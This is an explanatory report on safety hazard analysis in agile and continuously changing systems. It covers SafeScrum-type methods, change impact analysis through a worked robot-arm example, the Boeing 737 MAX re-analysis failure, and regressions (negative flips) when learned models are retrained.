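| Difficulty | Change in the "optimised" version |
|---|---|
| Some developers put features ahead of safety requirements, and the safety expert worked in another room at irregular times | A safety expert inside the team, as well as one outside it |
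| Unclear documents and little safety knowledge made communication hard | A weekly meeting of the two safety experts, and clearer safety stories and epics |
| Safety requirements arrived too late to influence design and testing | A meeting before sprint planning, where the safety experts and product owner compare the two backlogs |
| The team planned its safety work poorly at the start of a sprint | An agile safety plan that includes the STPA results |
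| Advance planning began too late | Advance planning that starts a week before the sprint planning meeting |
| Nobody had defined when a safety requirement was complete | Criteria in a "given, when, then" form |

A criterion for the robot arm might be: given that a worker is standing in front of the shelf, when the controller receives an order to fetch a parcel, then the arm stays below its safe speed.

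Three of the six difficulties were about timing. One developer found it hard to determine the safety requirements before the team had chosen the features for the next sprint. Another said that choosing the safety requirements at the planning meeting was too late to avoid conflicts with those features. The remedy was to begin safety planning during the last week of the previous sprint. The analysis for a three-week sprint therefore had to start about a week early, even in a student project with no outside assessor.

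The team used the optimised version from sprint 10 onward. Wang and colleagues report that the safety figures generally improved, but sprint 10 produced fewer safety requirements, and fewer accepted ones, than sprint 7. They attribute this to a settling-in period in sprint 10, when the internal safety expert was still learning STPA and the team completed only one round of it. In sprint 11 the team completed two rounds, and the figures rose. The team rejected no requirements in sprint 10 and two in sprint 11.

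These figures make it hard to credit the new roles and meetings with the improvement, because the number of findings changed with the number of rounds of STPA, and each sprint also added more software to analyse. Eight developers answered a second questionnaire about agility. Most ratings remained good, but the rating for technical design fell slightly. The internal safety expert had taken on the design work that safety staff and developers had to do together, so the quality of that work depended heavily on one person.

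In sprint 13, the researchers spent two hours interviewing a product owner and a Scrum Master from the German software company EPLAN. Both already used arrangements similar to S-Scrum's, with experts attending a technical meeting before each planning meeting and teams refining the next sprint's stories during the current one. They saw little conflict over priorities, partly because they had relatively few non-functional requirements, the category in which they placed safety. They were more cautious about having a safety expert inside the team, because a company would have to consider training, responsibility and the person's career. Their comments suggest that S-Scrum's meetings could fit into a company's routine, though neither of them had used S-Scrum at work.

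The study shows that a team can repeat STPA every three weeks and get usable requirements from it, but it can't show that this made the system safer. One author was both product owner and safety expert, and helped decide which findings counted and which requirements the team accepted. In the second stage, the product owner became the external safety expert, so the roles still overlapped. The safety figures cover only two sprints of each version. The students also knew that researchers could influence their grades, although Wang and colleagues kept the research separate from the final examination.

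The study also did not compare its team with one that did a single thorough analysis at the start. Such a team might have found the same hazards earlier, or missed those that depended on later design choices. Counting hazards also doesn't measure how much harm the analysis prevented. A team that found ten trivial hazards but missed a defective smoke alarm would have a higher count than a team that found only the alarm. Wang and colleagues did not test whether S-Scrum complied with IEC 61508, and they accept that their results may not apply to industry.

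### Per-sprint analysis on real drones

Dronology offers better evidence that a new feature can create a hazard that an earlier analysis could not have covered. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's process, SafetyScrum, requires a hazard analysis at the start of every sprint as well as a preliminary one. When rescue workers asked to launch drones from a boat, the team compared the request with existing features, including a command that sent a drone back to its launch point. On a river, the boat would probably have moved by then, and the drone would land in the water. Even if the boat had not moved, a GPS error could have brought the drone down on someone aboard. The team allowed launches from the boat but made the drones return to a safe place on the river bank.

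A session like this need not take long. Before a public river-rescue demonstration in April 2018, six team members spent about two and a half hours brainstorming and listed 66 potential hazards. They left most of the hardware hazards, such as broken propellers, to preflight inspections and checklists. But the team's analyses did not prevent the fall caused by the throttle.

SafetyScrum also has a rule for features that are finished before their safety requirements. At the end of each sprint, a "Safety Master" leads the team in deciding whether the software is safe to use. The team records any missing safety work as "safety debt" and may restrict use until the work is done. For example, Dronology could fly several drones at once before it had reliable collision avoidance, so the team continued its field tests only on flight routes that did not overlap. Such restrictions protect people only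 if operators follow them, and the debt can grow if the team postpones the difficult work every sprint.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser designed SafetyScrum and tried it on a project they led. They accept that a full evaluation would need a different project. Still, the boat example involved real equipment and a real request from users, and the hazard came from the interaction of two features that each seemed reasonable.

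### Use and guidance in industry

Several certification bodies told SafeScrum's developers in 2015 that they accepted the method, according to the developers' history of it, SINTEF's *SafeScrum*. The IEC 61508 committee also accepted the approach that year, though a few of its experts had opposed it at first. SINTEF adds that the standard's next edition mentions incremental development and includes more requirements on regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before.

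The same history reports that some manufacturers took up to half a year after coding ended to produce their safety case, a delay that sprints alone did not remove. SINTEF's researchers responded with a method for building the safety case during development. Myklebust and colleagues report that safety-critical teams can produce shippable code in sprints, though less often than other software teams. These accounts come from the method's own developers, and SINTEF's history gives no figures for defects or accidents.

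*Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) points out that SafeScrum makes a single development team, supported by an engineering team, responsible for safety and assumes that this team controls the product's whole development. The same is true of R-Scrum, a version of Scrum for regulated companies that includes audits at the end of each sprint. Neither method explains how to divide safety work among several teams, as large companies need to do. If one team builds the robot arm's camera software and another its controller, each could complete its own safety stories and miss a delay between the two components.

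*Introduction to the combined Application of Agile & Safety* (2021), from the German Electrical and Electronic Manufacturers' Association (ZVEI), gives guidance on using Scrum with ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. It lists Bosch, Hella and Elektrobit among the participating companies. Under this guidance, a company should already have a working quality management system, and a unit that develops safety-related software should already have a suitable process for doing so. The ISO 26262 hazard analysis stays in the concept phase, before software development.

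ZVEI fits safety work into sprints mainly by defining a series of maturity levels. The team must define what each version is safe enough to do, but the software doesn't have to be fully safe at the end of every sprint. A version for a closed proving ground can have a lower level than one for public roads, and the earliest sprints must not produce software for vehicle tests. The team puts safety work in the backlog and includes it in the "definition of done", the conditions a piece of work must meet to count as finished. The maturity levels are similar to Dronology's restrictions on flight routes, except that the team plans the levels in advance, so ZVEI warns against planning only one sprint at a time.

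The guidance is less strict than SafetyScrum about who manages safety. In a small project, the safety manager may also be the product owner, the Scrum Master or a developer, and ZVEI does not require the safety manager to be organisationally independent of the team. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser created a separate Safety Master role so that delivery deadlines would not overshadow safety concerns. A product owner who also manages safety has to weigh deadlines against safety without a second person, and Wang and colleagues treated this combination of roles as a weakness of their study. If a small team has no one to spare for a separate role, an outside assessor's checks become more important.

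ZVEI recommends involving assessors early and holding assessments alongside the project, especially for a company's first agile safety project. It warns that assessors may know little about agile methods. Short sprints help because each one covers the whole process from planning to testing, so an assessor can examine all of it within weeks. In a waterfall project, an assessor who visits during coding can judge the validation process only on paper.

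The guidance covers software that people write. ZVEI noted in 2021 that a large and growing share of vehicle functions was already data-driven, and that Scrum has no procedure for handling data.

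## After a change, how much of the analysis must be redone?

Engineers have to redo whatever depended on an assumption that is no longer true, and they can keep the rest. A change to the text on a screen may require no rework, while a change to one number in the software may mean redoing a constraint, several loss scenarios and a dozen tests. The hard part is finding the assumptions, because people record them in scattered documents or don't record them at all.

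### Change impact analysis, step by step

1. Describe the change precisely enough for someone outside the team to see how the new version differs from the old one.
2. Follow the traceability links from each changed part to the constraints, hazards and tests that depend on it, and to the parts on which it depends.
3. List the assumptions that the change breaks.
4. Redo the branches of the analysis that relied on those assumptions.
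5. Update the safety case, including the evidence behind each affected claim.

The first step is easy when a programmer edits a few lines of code, but harder when a team retrains a model such as the robot arm's hand detector, because nobody edits the model's behaviour directly.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes how a maker of industrial control systems analyses the impact of software changes. Its product dates from the 1980s, contains over a million lines of code and needs certification under IEC 61508. Hundreds of engineers around the world work on it, and they must analyse every change to the source code before making it. They use a template to record, among other things, whether the problem is safety-critical, how the change affects the system's general functions, and which shared library items it affects. The completed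 forms become a crucial part of the safety case that the company gives its outside assessor.

In a survey cited by *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023), safety experts reported "no effective mechanisms for managing change" in a safety case. Safety staff want to know why the system changed, what risk the change reduces and how it could affect safety. They often lack the technical knowledge to work this out themselves, and programmers who could explain it may not know that safety staff need the information.

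Developers traditionally check a safety case by hand. According to *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014), they decide whether each piece of evidence still supports its claim, look for new safety requirements that the argument omits, and review the argument's logic. Researchers have tried to automate part of this. For car software, *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes the aim as reusing as much of the old safety case as engineers soundly can.

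*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes one such algorithm, GSN-IA. It works on safety cases drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects each safety goal to its sub-goals and evidence. An engineer supplies models of the old and new systems, a record of their differences, the old safety case, and the links between that safety case and the old system. The algorithm traces the effects of the change through the system model and then through the safety case. Some of its searches stop at direct dependencies, and others follow the whole chain. It then marks each element of the safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse".

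The program's output is reliable only if the links are accurate and complete. If nobody recorded that the arm's speed limit depends on how early the camera detects a hand, the program may mark the camera tests "reuse" after a change to the speed limit. Someone has to create and maintain the links, and an engineer still has to recheck the marked elements.

### Three changes to the robot arm

Suppose the team building the warehouse robot arm wants to make three changes in one sprint. All the figures are invented. The arm may move at up to 0.25 metres per second within the worker's reach, and the controller stops it if a hand gets in the way. The analysts assumed that the camera would detect a hand at least 8 cm from the arm. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, during which the arm travels 5 cm, and the brakes then stop it within another 2 cm. The arm therefore stops within 7 cm, leaving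 1 cm to spare.

The first change is to the screen text, which will read "Parcel for bay 4" instead of "Bay 4". No constraint or loss scenario refers to this message, so the analyst records that the change has no effect on safety and moves on. The change could affect safety if the message told the worker when to reach for the parcel, because misleading text could cause the worker to reach too early.

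The second change is a heavier gripper, which raises the moving mass from 8 to 10 kg. The speed and reaction time stay the same, but the brakes now need 2.5 cm to stop the arm, which brings the total stopping distance to 7.5 cm. The assumption about clearance still holds, but with half the previous margin. The analyst must redo the braking test, because the earlier result came from a lighter arm, and check whether the bigger gripper blocks the camera's view of the worker's hands.

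The third change raises the speed limit from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s. This may be the smallest of the three changes for the programmer, since it alters a single number, but the arm now travels 10 cm before it begins to brake, so it can hit a hand that the camera detected 8 cm away. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so it quadruples, as does the braking distance if the brakes apply the same force.

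| | Original arm | Heavier gripper only | Higher speed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel before braking | 5 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Travel while braking | 2 cm | 2.5 cm | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| Total, against 8 cm of clearance | 7 cm | 7.5 cm | 18 cm | 20 cm |
| Kinetic energy | 0.25 joules | 0.31 joules | 1 joule | 1.25 joules |

Two assumptions no longer hold. The clearance is too small, and any evidence that a blow from the arm would cause no more than a bruise came from an arm with a fifth of the energy. The trace links also lead to the constraint on moves towards the shelf behind the worker, which uses the same safe speed. The team could find a way to detect hands from much further away, put up a barrier or keep the old limit. Whichever it chooses, it has to redo the loss scenarios about late detection and repeat the tests with gloved hands, but it does not have to reconsider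 whether injuring a worker is unacceptable.

### Which parts of an analysis last

The three changes did not affect the top of the analysis and mostly affected the bottom, as one would expect, since STPA builds each layer on the one above.

| Layer | What usually makes it out of date | Effect of the higher speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | New people affected, or a new purpose | None |
| Hazards | A new kind of dangerous state | None |
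| Safety constraints | A new hazard, or a new figure for an old one | The wording stands, but the figure needs new support |
| Control structure | A new component, command or source of feedback | None, unless the team adds a sensor |
| Loss scenarios | New parts, timing, surroundings or habits | Several need new analysis |
| Tests | Almost any change in behaviour | Most tests involving speed need repeating |

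A team can therefore settle the losses, hazards and constraints on the whole system before its first sprint, and draw a rough control structure. Detailed loss scenarios for parts not yet chosen will probably have to be redone, so it makes sense to write them in the sprint when the team chooses those parts. SafeScrum's two backlogs reflect the same pattern. The table comes from reasoning about STPA, not from measurements, so it is only a guide to where to look first.

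The upper layers can also change suddenly. If the company sells the same arm to a shop, the people within reach will include children, who are shorter than warehouse workers and have had no training. Even if the code is identical, the analyst has to start again from the losses. A check that starts only when someone edits the code would miss this change.

### Modular safety arguments

Engineers can limit the spread of a change by dividing the safety case into modules. Each module has a claim that other modules may rely on and a list of the conditions under which the claim holds. For the robot arm, the braking module's claim might be that the arm stops within 7 cm of the point where the camera detects a hand. Its conditions would include the speed limit, the moving mass and the reaction time. The camera module's claim would be that the camera detects hands at least 8 cm away.

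Suppose the team rewrites the camera software. If new tests show that it still detects hands at 8 cm and reacts as quickly as before, the team can replace the evidence in the camera module and leave the braking module alone. If the distance falls to 6 cm, the camera module's claim no longer holds, and the team has to look at every module that relies on it.

This works only if the list of conditions is complete. An analyst who tested the brakes with the old gripper might not have thought to record its mass, because there was only one gripper at the time. Someone still has to review how the modules work together, and that person needs enough authority to reopen a module that its owners consider finished.

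### Safety tests on every build

Vöst and Wagner (2016), in *Keeping Continuous Deliveries Safe*, proposed generating safety tests from the hazard analysis and running them with the other automated tests on every build. Vöst worked at BMW, and Wagner was one of the Stuttgart researchers behind S-Scrum. They wanted teams to keep the analysis under version control, like source code, so that a change to either one would start a new build. If the software failed a safety test, the build would fail and the new version would not reach customers.

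For the robot arm, a tool could start from the unsafe control action in which the controller commands a full-speed move while a hand is within reach. The generated test would simulate a hand there, order a parcel and check the speed the controller commands. Vöst and Wagner pointed to an existing tool, XSTAMPP, that could generate some or all of the test cases from an STPA analysis.

They also worried that SafeScrum's separate backlogs might let a team schedule a software change in one sprint and the matching safety work in another. In their scheme, each work item lists the safety requirements it affects, and the developer updates the analysis, if necessary, before adding the code to the shared version. A programming tool could help by showing the hazards and unsafe control actions connected with the lines being edited. Safety engineers would remain responsible for the whole system, since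 each developer sees only part of it.

The three changes to the robot arm show what such tests would and wouldn't catch. The new screen text passes, as it should. The higher speed limit fails a test that still uses 0.25 m/s, which is useful, because it forces someone to notice. But the developer might respond by changing the figure in the analysis to 0.5. The tool would then generate a new test, the software would pass, and nobody would have thought about the 8 cm. The heavier gripper might not cause a failure at all, because the software is the same as before and a simulated arm has whatever mass the programmer gave it. (BMW's industry does better here, since carmakers install software on the real control units before they test it as a system.)

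Generated tests also cover only the scenarios already in the analysis. Until someone thought of gloves, the tests would have simulated only bare hands, and every build would have passed. If the warehouse hires shorter workers or changes the lighting, no new build starts, because no developer has edited anything.

Vöst and Wagner recognised several of these dangers. Developers without safety training might guess at the effects of a change, and managers might trust the automatic checks so much that they stopped doing full analyses. Vöst and Wagner concluded that teams would still have to re-evaluate the whole analysis after a certain time. They also wrote in October 2016 that nobody had automated the whole path from a changed safety requirement to a finished test, and that they had no experience of their proposed method in practice. Such tests are still worthwhile where a constraint is already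 known and easy to measure, because they check it the same way on every build.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure of re-analysis comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, which was neither an agile project nor a learning system. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted it in March 2017. The software at fault used a fixed table of values. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

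The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee explained in 2020 that Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, and the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the rules required in a tight high-speed turn. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, which it read from one sensor at a time. In both crashes a faulty sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

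Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds during development because flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at those speeds. AIN (2020), reporting on a timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, says the modifications significantly increased MCAS's ability to lower the nose.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, compared versions of the 737 MAX's flight control software with versions of its analysis. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had analysed failures using Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the system safety assessment after Revision C because it considered high speed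 the critical case. The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software.

The inspector general's timeline (DOT OIG, 2020) complicates this account. The newspaper The Columbian reported that Boeing did revise a hazard assessment in 2016, after making MCAS more powerful. It classed a false activation as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and it did not submit the document to the FAA. So Boeing seems to have revisited part of the analysis, kept a doubtful assumption in it and left other parts unchanged.

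The four-second assumption mattered a great deal because MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The four seconds came from FAA guidance on reaction times, which JATR could find no studies to support. The guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In 2012, according to House Transportation Committee staff, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic".

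Other assumptions came from earlier aircraft. Boeing had long assumed that crews could deal with a false angle-of-attack reading, but on the MAX the same fault could also set off MCAS while the crew was handling several alarms. JATR found that MCAS had invalidated the old assumption in some conditions and that nobody had formally retested it. Boeing recorded such assumptions in "coordination sheets" kept apart from the main requirements, with no obvious way to check that they stayed valid.

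The FAA's rules required the manufacturer of a modified aircraft to examine each change and the areas affected by the change. This made it easy to miss the most important link, from the angle-of-attack sensor to MCAS. The sensor was the same as before and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside both categories, even though it affected MCAS. JATR's members recommended that the FAA also require manufacturers to examine "areas affecting a change". To find both kinds of area, an engineer has to follow traceability links in both directions.

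Boeing's choice of a worst case also made the problem harder to see. Its aircraft-level analysis considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It did not separately analyze a false reading from a single sensor, the simpler fault that occurred in both crashes.

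Boeing also described the change poorly, and impact analysis is weak protection when the person who describes a change gains from making it sound small. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that at a meeting with the FAA in May 2012, Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification of an existing system, and two lines of text in 482 slides mentioned it. A Boeing employee wrote in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". FAA test pilots knew that MCAS was later made more powerful, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. The inspector general's final report, as quoted by The Columbian, says the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes.

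Investigators disagreed about whether a completely new certification would have helped. Experts consistently told a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that it would have produced neither closer scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. The House Transportation Committee staff thought it might have led to a fuller examination of how MCAS interacted with everything else, and quoted a Boeing engineer who called the special committee's conclusion "utterly incorrect". The evidence is not enough to decide who was right, but a new certification would not by itself have corrected the four-second assumption, which came from guidance that also applied to new aircraft.

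Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA reviewed its design again. The safety issues listed by FAA (2022) include the use of a single sensor, MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its authority over the stabiliser. Engineers could have raised all three from the design documents, without data from passenger flights.

### When small changes add up

A team can examine every change and still end up with an unsafe system. The original robot arm stops within 7 cm, and its clearance is 8 cm. One team fits the heavier gripper, which raises the stopping distance to 7.5 cm. In the same month, another team installs better image-processing software, which adds 0.03 seconds to the reaction time. On the original arm, the stopping distance would then be 7.75 cm, so the second team also approves its change. With both changes, the arm needs 8.25 cm to stop and can hit the worker's hand.

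The second team would have found the problem if it had started from an analysis that included the new gripper. This is the practical reason for updating the safety case after every change, even when the conclusion stays the same. Recording how much margin remains also helps, because the next engineer can't tell from the word "acceptable" alone that half the margin has gone.

Some cumulative effects are harder to measure. Each new cockpit alarm may be sensible by itself, but as alarms are added, the crew may become less able to deal with several at once. JATR concluded that the FAA's process for modified aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. Parts of the 737's design dated from its original certification in 1967, and the panel found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer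 support modern safety improvements. Even the special committee that saw no benefit in a new certificate wanted the FAA to require consideration of "the impact of multiple changes over time".

The usual remedy is to repeat the whole analysis periodically, even if no single change seems to require it. A team can set re-analysis triggers in advance. A trigger is an event, an interval or a measured threshold after which the team must repeat the analysis. For the robot arm, the triggers might be a new type of customer, twelve months since the last full analysis, or a total stopping distance above 7.5 cm. The team could use measurements from arms in use to set the thresholds. Vöst and Wagner did not say how long the interval should be, and the right length presumably depends on how fast the product changes and how badly it could hurt someone. If the team chooses the triggers before it is under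 deadline pressure, it will find it harder to argue that the latest change is too small to require re-analysis.

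## What is different when capabilities are learned?

An engineer who edits ordinary software can usually trace the effects from the changed lines to the parts that depend on them. Retraining a model can alter its behaviour on any input, so the engineer has no small set of changed parts to start from. There may also be no complete list of what the model does, because its designers did not specify its learned capabilities (the things it can do because of training) and may discover them only by testing.

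### Why tracing a change fails

Suppose the robot arm's team wants the hand detector to recognise gloved hands better. The team adds 5,000 photographs of gloved hands to the training data and trains the detector again. The detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce errors on the photographs. No programmer has reserved separate weights for gloves and bare hands, so an adjustment that helps with gloves may also affect how the detector responds to bare hands, sleeves or cardboard.

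The trace links still lead from the detector to every constraint and test that relies on it, but they don't help the team choose among those tests. When someone raised the arm's speed limit, an engineer could tell that the assumption of 8 cm of clearance had broken. After retraining, any assumption about the detector might have broken. Comparing the old and new weights wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell from them which hands the detector will now miss.

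Modules help less here than with ordinary software. The team can treat the whole detector as one module of the safety case, but it can't divide the detector itself in the same way.

The lack of a list of functions matters most for general-purpose models. In STPA, the analyst goes through the commands that designers gave each controller. The hand detector has one intended function, so the analyst at least knows what to test. A language model may write computer code, translate and answer medical questions, although its developers did not specify each of those functions. The analyst can check an ability for dangerous uses only if someone has noticed or imagined that ability.

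### A higher score with 30 new failures

Suppose the team tests both detectors on the same 1,000 images. The old detector gets 950 right and the new one gets 960 right. The new detector gets 40 of the old one's 50 errors right, but it fails on 30 images that the old one got right.

| | New detector right | New detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old detector wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
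| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The score has risen from 95 to 96 per cent, yet three-quarters of the new detector's errors are ones the old detector did not make. The team could not have worked this out from the two scores, because a rise from 950 to 960 is consistent with anything from no new failures and 10 repairs to 40 new failures and 50 repairs.

Researchers call each of the 30 new failures a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that go from right to wrong, which is 30 out of 1,000, or 3.0 per cent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 30 out of 950, or 3.2 per cent. This second rate is the chance that a case the old model got right now fails.

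The danger depends on what the 30 images show, which neither rate measures. If they are blurred photographs of empty conveyor belts, the new detector may be safer than the old one, but if they all show gloved hands in dim light, the arm has become more dangerous for the evening shift even though the average has improved. Workers may also have learned to allow for the old detector's mistakes, and they have no warning of the new ones.

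### How often models regress

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips in image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. They compared two copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3 per cent, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent without improving the score. Running the same training again can therefore be a change that needs testing.

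Even a large improvement can introduce new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, a much older network, with one that made far fewer errors, about 3 per cent of the images still went from right to wrong. Adding data may not prevent this either. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes retraining on the old and new data together as a straightforward approach that improves performance but leads to a high rate of negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

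Retesting only the borderline cases would save time but could miss some failures. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that a model can lose even answers that its predecessor gave with high confidence. It adds that flips are most likely when developers add new categories, as the robot's team would if it taught the detector to recognise tools as well as hands. Counting flips can also miss a loss of robustness. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an updated model may still classify an image correctly but less robustly than before.

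Sheng and Lu found similar regressions in language models whose weights are public. Their main tests covered five updates, each within one family of models, such as from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale, but the newer one chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems that they counted, and after each update the new model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems the old one had solved. That is a loss of at least 8 per cent (10 out of 125) in each update.

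These models were small by 2026 standards, with seven to nine billion weights. Sheng and Lu took only one answer per problem and did not let the models reason at length before answering. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the largest models, but they show that a newer version can be better on average and still fail at tasks its predecessor could do.

Flips can also appear without a new language model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips when developers replace the retriever, the component that finds documents for a system to use. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers also use flips to measure what language models lose when developers train them to suit people's preferences. Training meant to make a model safer could therefore break something else that the safety case relies on.

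Developers can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty when the new model's output differed from the old model's, and made it heavier on examples the old model had got right. This cut the flip rate on one set of images from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, with almost no change in overall accuracy, but would still leave about 24 new failures per 1,000 images. Combining the outputs of many networks reduced the rate to 1.70 per cent, but required about 15 times as many weights.

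Developers can also keep the old model and send it the inputs on which the new one seems likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried to predict those inputs from measures such as the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No measure was best for every task or every update.

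A safety team should therefore keep a separate set of tests for each constraint and compare the two versions case by case. Each set must also be large enough to reveal a low miss rate. Suppose the new detector passes all 50 tests with gloved hands. A detector that misses 6 per cent of gloved hands would pass 50 independent tests about 4.5 per cent of the time (0.94^50). Passing all 50 therefore makes a miss rate above 6 per cent unlikely, but it can't rule out 3 or 4 per cent. If a gloved worker reaches for a parcel every minute, even a 3 per cent miss rate would mean more than one missed hand an hour on average.

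### Analysing the process around the model

Even if developers can't trace a change through a model's weights, they can describe how they collected the data, trained the model and put it to use. Rismani and colleagues built their adaptation of STPA around those processes. In the 2026 revision of *From Silos to Systems*, they call it PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and base it on three cases.

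| System | How it works | How the researchers studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning, Netherlands | A linear regression model estimates a premature baby's risk of infection, and a doctor decides what to do | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper about the model |
| Insulin controller, Canada | A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from rewards, sets each dose without a person's approval | Regular meetings over several months with two researchers, one of whom worked on such programs |
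| Text-to-image tools | A generative model draws pictures from an artist's written descriptions | The interviews and artists' workshop behind *Beyond the ML Model* |

The lead author did the analyses, and colleagues and specialists checked them. The first two systems were still at the research stage. The Dutch hospital ran the sepsis model in "shadow mode", meaning that doctors did not use its predictions.

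The first step of STPA needed the most reinterpretation. Rismani and colleagues included performance losses, such as wasted time, and social losses, such as a loss of privacy or creativity, as well as deaths and injuries. They also drew the boundaries of each analysis around development and use instead of around the model. Developers could choose the data and the design but had little control over what the model learned from them.

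In the sepsis case, this led to a hazard in the training data. Some clinical measurements might exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could score well by detecting the doctor's suspicion, and then fail to give the early warning the hospital wanted. An analyst can find this problem by asking when and why staff recorded each measurement.

The text-to-image case needed a narrower boundary. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague, because people could use the tools for almost anything. They chose one use instead, a film-maker preparing a storyboard for a client. This let them identify who had control over a misleading picture, including the film-maker, who wrote the prompt and decided whether to publish the result. But that part of the analysis does not cover the tools' other uses.

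In the second step, the same component could occupy different places in the control structure. The sepsis warning is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model in effect controls them. A change in hospital policy could therefore create new unsafe control actions even if the model stayed the same.

The third step needed little adaptation. For the insulin pump and its software, the researchers found 17 unsafe control actions, such as setting too large a dose or delivering it late. For the text-to-image tools, they found 47 across three analyses, 22 of which concerned preparing training data. Many of those arose between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical risks might send its filtering requirements after the product team had processed the data.

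In the fourth step, Rismani and colleagues added loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards, perhaps because of retraining, an update or a new group of users. In the text-to-image case, a team might block images using an old threshold that it had chosen for a different purpose. Nothing would have broken, but the threshold would no longer suit the tool.

### Hazards that emerge over time

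Rismani and colleagues argue that PHASE helps analysts keep up with such changes because each kind of change has a place in the control structure. New model outputs appear as different control actions. A change in what the model has learned appears in its process model, the stored picture a controller acts on. A change in how developers evaluate the model appears in the feedback they receive.

The three cases don't test this argument for repeating the analysis. The researchers report no second analysis after a model had been retrained or had adapted to a patient, so they can't say how many new hazards it would have found or how much of the first analysis would still have applied. They also acknowledge that results depend on the analyst and that three cases can't represent all AI systems.

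Their guideline recommends updating the analysis, "especially if there are changes in the control structure diagram". For a learned component, that would be a weak trigger on its own. When the robot's team retrains the hand detector, the diagram stays the same and doesn't show the 30 new failures. The team would need a second trigger, such as any retraining or any negative flip in the gloved-hand tests.

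### DeepSTPA looks inside the model

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous vehicles. In almost all of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation; the review's table marks two as also covering development. No analyst looked inside a learned component. Analysts studying an emergency brake might conclude that the learned component could fail to order braking, but they would not trace that failure to the training decisions that made it likely.

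Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It adds control loops for preparing the data or simulated environment, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. It also divides the model into its layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, and compared the result with an ordinary STPA of an emergency brake by other researchers.

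One unsafe control action in their analysis is a developer providing an incomplete reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. If the developer leaves out a secondary goal, the system may learn to brake badly. Another concerns a layer that extracts features from images, which may discard details needed for braking if its settings are too coarse. Ordinary STPA of the finished vehicle would identify the missing brake command but not these causes.

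The development loops are the more useful half for a team that retrains often. People choose the reward function and the data, so they can record each version and link it to the hazards it might affect. When the robot's team adds photographs of gloves, it can at least trace who chose them and which tests should follow. The team can use these links to decide where to investigate, but not to determine how the detector's behaviour has changed.

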